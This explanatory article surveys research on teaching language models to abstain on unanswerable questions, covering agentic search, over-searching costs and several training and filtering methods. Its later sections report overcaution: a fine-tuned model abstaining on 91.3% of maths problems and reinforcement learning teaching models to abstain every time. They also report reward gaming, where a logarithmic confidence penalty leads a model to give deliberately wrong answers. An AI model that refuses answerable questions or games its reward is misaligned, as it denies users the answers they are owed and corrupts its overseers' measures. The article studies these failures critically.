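If the first search finds too little, a system can search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system sold by Google that does this. One component checks whether the passages are sufficient, lists what is missing and requests another search. In the paper's example, a doctor asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the system searches for "rashes" and finds the missing record.

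In Google's own tests, the system correctly answered 90.1% of 824 questions when it also had to choose among four collections of documents. Those questions have answers in the documents, so the score doesn't measure what the system does when the patient's records don't mention allergies.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested that situation with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable ones are about the unknown future, some contain a false premise (such as how many eggs tigers lay), and some leave out necessary details. Nine models answered with and without a search tool.

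Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. By the published averages, it lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%, but much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models abstained on average 52.7% of the time without search and 50.2% with it. Search therefore changed abstention little for most of the models, and the larger problem is that they answered about half of the unanswerable questions with or without it.

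Searching for an answer that doesn't exist also costs money. Xie and colleagues measure this in tokens per correct response:

cost of a question = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

One measure of resource use divides the total for all questions by the number that the model handled correctly, whether by answering or abstaining. A 300-token reply that required two searches and 2,000 tokens of reading would count as 1,800. On average, search doubled the resources used per correct response, from 382 to 765. Most models used the most resources when they answered a question that had no answer, because they kept searching for one.

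Xie and colleagues suggest that this happens because documents mostly record what people know. A search for the president of the United States in 2075 will find pages about presidents and elections, but few where someone has written that nobody knows the answer. They had a language model sort the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when all the relevant evidence seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of it indicated there was none. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions were classified as indicating that there was no answer.

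That difference may partly reflect the questions. If many web pages call a problem unsolved, the model probably learned this in training and would have abstained without searching. Xie and colleagues also added to the collection ten artificial documents per question that said the question could not be answered. Average abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%, possibly because the search program ranked these documents too low for the model to see them. Telling the models that they could abstain raised abstention more, to 60.2%, and adding examples of good abstentions to the prompt raised it to 63.4%. Each of these prompts lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points.

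## Can models learn to abstain without refusing what they could answer?

Instructions alone do not stop models from inventing answers. Even with examples of good abstentions in the prompt, the search-equipped models described above answered more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Training can change a model's behaviour more, but the easiest way for a model to avoid mistakes is to abstain on nearly everything.

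### What caution costs

The model in the calibration example answered 100 questions, all of which had answers, and got 52 right. Suppose it now withholds its least confident answers first:

| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error among answers given | Score if an error costs 1 point | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52 | 48 | 48% | 4 | −92 |
| 80% | 47 | 33 | 41% | 14 | −52 |
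| 60% | 39 | 21 | 35% | 18 | −24 |
| 40% | 28 | 12 | 30% | 16 | −8 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The error rate falls from 48% at full coverage to 30% at 40% coverage. Reducing coverage this far removes 36 wrong answers but also 24 right ones, which become false abstentions. Abstaining on every question removes all the errors and all the useful answers. The model scores best at 60% coverage if the penalty for an error is 1 point, but always abstaining is the best option in the table if the penalty is 3 points.

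Withholding a model's least confident answers lowers its error rate only if its confidence is a reasonable guide to whether it is right. In *Knowing When Not to Answer: Abstention-Aware Scientific Reasoning*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban scored confidence by how clearly a text supported or contradicted a claim. On a set of scientific claims, withholding the least confident fifth of answers lowered the error rate by 9 to 11 percentage points for all six models tested. On medical questions, it raised the error rate for all six. GPT-4o mini's error rate rose from 51.5% to 56.0% because the system withheld about twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

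### Fine-tuning a model to admit uncertainty

A simple method is to find out what the model doesn't know and train it to say so. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, did this in three steps:

1. The model answers each training question once.
2. A program compares the answer with the reference answer and sorts the question into a "certain" or an "uncertain" set.
3. The model is fine-tuned on the reference answers, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain one.

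They tested models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, all now very old, on three sets of unanswerable questions. One was the unanswerable part of SelfAware, and the others contained false premises or invented concepts. The trained models declined 87% to 99% of these questions. With ordinary fine-tuning, the same models declined only 1% to 35%, although their prompts allowed them to decline.

The three sets contained no answerable questions, so the high scores may not show transfer to new kinds of unanswerable question. A model that was unsure about anything unlike its training data would have scored just as well. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones on unfamiliar subjects. On one dataset, this score rose from 64 to 77 for the largest model but fell from 78 to 75 for the middle-sized one.

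*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later found severe false abstention with a stricter version of the method. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if none was right. After training on factual questions, the model solved 2.4% of a set of school maths problems, down from 83.0% before training, and abstained on 91.3%.

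Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions also cut the maths score, to 16.3%. The training evidently damaged the model's ability to do maths, so some of its abstentions may have been justified. But a user would still have lost nearly all the answers the original model could give. This result suggests that the model learned "I don't know" as a reply to unfamiliar material more than it learned to judge each question.

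### Three rewards instead of two

Reinforcement learning lets the model try several replies and learn from their scores. Wei and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. These scores match Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule with the required confidence set to 50%.

Their algorithm compares each reply's reward with the average for a group of replies to the same question, then makes above-average replies more likely and below-average ones less likely. The table shows each reply's reward minus the group average. It omits a later rescaling, which doesn't change the signs.

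| Replies in the group | Average reward | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 abstention, 1 wrong | −0.5 | – | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 right, 1 abstention, 2 wrong | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 right, 1 abstention, 1 wrong | +0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

The model becomes more likely to abstain when its wrong answers outnumber its right ones, and less likely when it usually answers correctly. If abstentions and wrong answers both scored −1, the two replies in the first row would get the same score and the model would learn nothing from them.

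The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. Its wrong answers fell from 43.5% of questions to 19.4%, while its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. When they trained it with only two rewards, it answered 60.3% of questions right and 39.5% wrong. The more cautious model therefore gave about 4 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the two-reward model, but also 20 fewer wrong ones. Averaged over four datasets, it gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

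Changing the reward for abstention shows how quickly the exchange gets worse:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Going from the first row to the second loses about 1 right answer per 100 questions and prevents 7 or 8 wrong ones. Going from the second to the third loses another 6 right answers and prevents fewer than 4 wrong ones.

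This method transferred to maths much better than fine-tuning did. On the same school problems, the model abstained on only 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than it solved before training, so it had not learned to decline everything unfamiliar. It abstained on 84.5% of a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, so it had learned something about its own chances of success.

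That is still different from recognising that evidence is missing. The test questions in these comparisons generally had known answers, and Wei and colleagues didn't separate questions whose documents lacked the answer from questions the model found difficult. Their results don't show whether the model would notice that a request for a dose left out the dog's weight.

### When a model learns only to abstain

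Training with three rewards can also fail badly. Arora and colleagues found that the usual algorithms could teach a model to abstain every time. They gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value c, between 0 and 1, for a safe alternative. When c is 0.5, this is Wei and colleagues' scheme on a different scale.

In a maze game, a small network could either try to reach the goal or go to a safe square that was easy to reach. When c was 0.3 or higher, the standard method quickly trained the network to choose the safe square every time. When c was 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. In Minesweeper, a language model trained with c at 0.5 made no errors but also solved no puzzles.

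The cause lies in how these methods learn. If all the sampled replies are abstentions, they all earn the same reward, so no reply is better than average and nothing pushes the model back towards answering. Arora and colleagues therefore changed what the training maximises:

objective = (1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The first logarithm makes a small gain in the chance of success count ten times as much when that chance is 1% as when it is 10%. The objective therefore keeps pushing a model that has almost stopped attempting answers back toward attempting them.

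They called the method GracefulRL. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, its most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems and right answers by 3.1 percentage points. The model had originally solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so this setting lost at least 15% of those. The same figures imply that at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong. This setting trained the model with c at 0.8, which makes guessing better than abstaining only if the chance of success is above 80%.

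The new objective probably explains part of this gap, because it doesn't reward exactly the same behaviour as the original scheme. Suppose a model can solve a problem in 10% of attempts. With c at 0.8, the original rewards favour always abstaining, but the new objective is highest when the model attempts an answer about 22% of the time, because the pressure that keeps the model from abstaining on every problem also preserves some guessing.

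In Minesweeper, however, caution did not reduce success. With c at 0.5, GracefulRL solved 77.4% of puzzles and made errors on 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model trained on success alone. The researchers suggest that avoiding risky moves kept the board winnable.

The maths-trained model's AbstentionBench score is the main evidence that its training carries over to unanswerable questions, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. About 45% of the sampled questions were unanswerable, so a program that abstained on every question would have a pooled F1 of about 0.62. The most cautious setting's average of 0.677 isn't far above that, and the ordinary model's 0.590 is below it. The appendix doesn't give false-abstention rates, so some of the improvement may come from abstaining more often on all questions. Abstentions were also counted by exact wording for one model and by a judge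 model for the other.

The model's written reasoning suggests the same thing. Before abstaining on a maths problem, it might write that the problem was taking too long, that it couldn't recall a technique, or that an intermediate result was impossible. These are reasonable grounds for doubting an answer, but they concern the model's ability. None of its training problems had a necessary fact deliberately left out.

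### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach lets the model answer every question but trains it to attach an accurate probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call theirs RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reward, where correct is 1 or 0 and q is the model's stated confidence:

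reward = correct − (q − correct)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer scores −0.01.

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is p. The expected penalty is then p(1 − p), and the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model still gains by finding better answers. A logarithmic penalty also favours honest probabilities, but it can reward a model more for answering wrongly on purpose. With a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward for an honest attempt is 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, earns 0.

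Damani and colleagues showed this on a toy task. With the logarithmic penalty, the model gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, so it had perfect calibration but no right answers. With the squared penalty, it got 34.4% right and had a calibration error of only 0.02.

With RLCR, a developer has to choose a confidence threshold and withhold answers that score below it, so the number of false abstentions depends on that choice. When Arora and colleagues used RLCR this way on maths problems, it gave fewer correct answers than GracefulRL at the same error rate. During training on the larger of their two models, accuracy peaked at around 400 steps and then declined while the confidence scores kept improving. The smaller model used only the confidence values 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

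In principle, RLCR could also cover questions with no answer, since the right confidence for any substantive answer to them is 0. But a model trained only on answerable questions has learned how often it gets those wrong, so it may give 95% confidence to the only phrase in a passage that looks like the name of a treaty, even when the passage doesn't answer the question.

### Deciding which answers to release

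A developer can also leave the model's answers unchanged and train a separate selector to decide which ones users see. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions without documents.

Their scoring rule is Kalai and colleagues' rule on a different scale. With a required confidence of τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ, and an abstention earns 0. If τ is 0.85, one wrong answer cancels out more than five right ones.

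The selector works after the model has proposed an answer:

1. A scorer reads the question and the answer, and compares how strongly it favours "True" and "False" as the next word.
2. A formula fitted to 500 other questions converts the difference into a probability that the answer is right.
3. The system releases the answer if that probability is above τ, and otherwise replies "IDK".

The baseline used the original model to score answers with the P(True) method of Kadavath and colleagues. For the learned selector, Terven and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on 8,000 proposed answers labelled right or wrong. They tested both at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on two sets of questions. The results below are in points per question.

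| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA error | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open error | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scorer | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the learned selector released more answers and made fewer mistakes among them, but the improvement is smaller than the averages suggest. Nearly all the extra coverage came from the stricter threshold, at which the original scorer released just two of 2,000 answers. At the looser threshold of 0.65, both released about 40%, and the learned selector reduced the error from 23.0% to 16.2%.

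The learned selector also withheld many right answers. It released about 26 right answers per 100 questions, while another filter, given exactly the same proposed answers, released about 46. So for at least 19 of every 100 questions, the system responded "IDK" even though it had a right answer available.

The selector's probabilities didn't transfer well to NQ-Open, a set of Google search questions. At a threshold of 0.85, which should keep errors below 15%, 33.8% of the released answers were wrong. Strict grading explains some of this. A person reviewed 75 NQ-Open responses and found that 19 the grading program had marked wrong were right. After these corrections, the selector's score was close to zero but still not reliably better than always abstaining.

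Terven and colleagues also trained four versions of the model itself by reinforcement learning, running each three times. They varied how many replies the algorithm compared, whether each question appeared with several thresholds, and whether the penalty matched the threshold in the prompt. None of these changes helped consistently, and their effects changed direction between runs.

The finding applies only to those three changes, not to reinforcement learning in general. All four trained versions were far more cautious than the untrained model, which answered 79% of TriviaQA questions with an error rate of 43%, even when told the threshold. The trained versions answered 28% to 46%, with error rates of 22% to 31%. But only one of them scored better than always abstaining, and only slightly.

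When every reply in a group is an answer, raising τ lowers all their rewards by the same amount and leaves the differences unchanged. The penalty then has no effect, and the model learns which answer is better but not when to abstain. The runs were also small, with 504 training questions each, so they don't contradict Wei and colleagues' results.

The selector learns to recognise answers that are likely to be wrong but doesn't change how the model answers. Every question in the study had a reference answer, so the experiment doesn't test how the selector handles missing evidence. A selector that also read the passage could learn to check for missing evidence, as Joren and colleagues' method does with its sufficiency verdict.

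### Stopping a model that keeps expressing doubt

Reasoning models often write that information is missing and then answer anyway. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, use these expressions of doubt without retraining the model. They compared the reasoning for 400 pairs of maths problems, one in each pair with the necessary information and one without, and listed 102 phrases that signal doubt, such as "impossible to determine".

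A program then counts these phrases as the model writes. Every 250 tokens, it calculates their density by dividing the count so far by the number of tokens so far. For example, four phrases in the first 500 tokens give a density of 0.008. If the density is above a threshold, the program stops the model.

The program sets the threshold using the model's reasoning on ordinary, answerable problems. It records the highest density reached on each problem, then chooses a threshold that about 5% of the problems would exceed. This limits false stops as long as users' questions resemble these problems. The developer doesn't need examples of unanswerable questions at this stage.

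The table gives averages over 12 open reasoning models on four sets of problems.

| Problems | Answerable, stopped | Unanswerable, stopped | Unanswerable, model abstained without the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 5.4% | 70.9% | 6.8% |
| UMWP | 5.5% | 48.7% | 9.0% |
| MiP | 3.2% | 73.4% | 1.1% |
| MMLU (maths) | 2.6% | 75.3% | 0.5% |

The program caught far more unanswerable problems than the models did alone, with few false stops. It did worst on UMWP, partly because the models often finished those problems before the first check at 250 tokens. Two prompts that encouraged the models to abstain or criticize the question barely helped, and abstention never rose above 16%.

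Phrase counting rarely stopped answerable problems, even though its threshold came from only one kind of maths problem. A probe on Qwen3-14B's activations caught more unanswerable problems, but it also stopped about 40% of the answerable ones in MiP and MMLU, compared with about 6% for phrase counting.

The method works only if the model already expresses uncertainty in its reasoning, so it can't catch an invented treaty name if the reasoning never mentions that the passage lacks one. Xie, Wang and colleagues estimate that counting phrases finds 82% to 85% of what a trained classifier could detect from the same text, so better counting would add little. Training could also remove the signal, since a model rewarded only for right answers isn't rewarded for writing "impossible to determine".

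### Training on evidence that is missing

Few of these methods teach a model to compare a question with its documents. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024) addresses this more directly with Trust-Align, which trains a model to base its answers on retrieved documents and to decline when it should.

Trust-Align uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. For example, if the documents don't name the Brooklyn Bridge's designer, the preferred reply could be "The documents do not say" and the rejected one "John Roebling". If a document does name him, the two replies would swap roles.

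A model trained on only the first kind of pair could learn to respond "The documents do not say" to every question. If it is trained on both kinds, as with MuSiQue's paired questions, it can't tell from the wording whether a question is answerable and has to read the documents. How often the model abstains wrongly will depend partly on the balance between the two kinds.

The maths experiments by Shi and colleagues also suggest that training needs to include examples of missing information. When a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable, their three larger models learned to abstain on most unanswerable maths problems, usually with a small loss of accuracy. This is a better trade-off than most of the others described here.

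### Better replies than "I don't know"

Suppose Bella's owner asks how long to give the tablets and whether they are safe with Bella's arthritis medicine. The vet's note gives the duration as seven days but doesn't mention arthritis medicine. A good reply gives the seven days and explains that the note doesn't cover the other medicine. Replying "I don't know" would withhold the duration, which the owner needs, and "Seven days, and yes" would include a dangerous guess.

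To reply like this, a system has to judge the parts of a question separately. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban do something similar by splitting a claim into the conditions it depends on and checking whether the evidence supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each one.

Their results also show how this can go wrong. For medical questions, the system answered "yes" if the evidence supported at least one essential condition and contradicted none. At 80% coverage, about 66% of the answers produced with GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large were wrong, compared with 47% when the system checked each question as a whole. The rule for "yes" may be part of the reason, because the system could answer the whole question with support for only one condition. A partial answer would show the reader which conditions were still unresolved.

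When the user knows the missing detail, asking for it is better than abstaining. Suppose a right answer scores +1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −1. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing a dog's correct dose without knowing its weight, guessing scores −0.8 on average. If asking for the weight raises that chance to 90%, asking scores 0.8 on average, minus the inconvenience of an extra message. If the model already has a 90% chance without asking, the question inconveniences the user without improving the answer.

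Training that ends after a single reply can't reward a clarifying question more than "I don't know", because it scores the question before the user has responded. Arora and colleagues mention that a model could tell the user it is stuck or hand the task to another model instead of failing, but their language experiments tested only "I don't know" and cautious play in Minesweeper. Xie, Wang and colleagues leave developers to decide whether a stopped model should ask for clarification, summarise its reasoning or abstain.

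Models can also overuse partial answers and clarifying questions. A model could ask for more detail on every request, or add enough caveats to a guess to avoid a penalty. Developers would therefore have to test for both behaviors on answerable questions too, and penalize a needless clarifying question as they would a false abstention.
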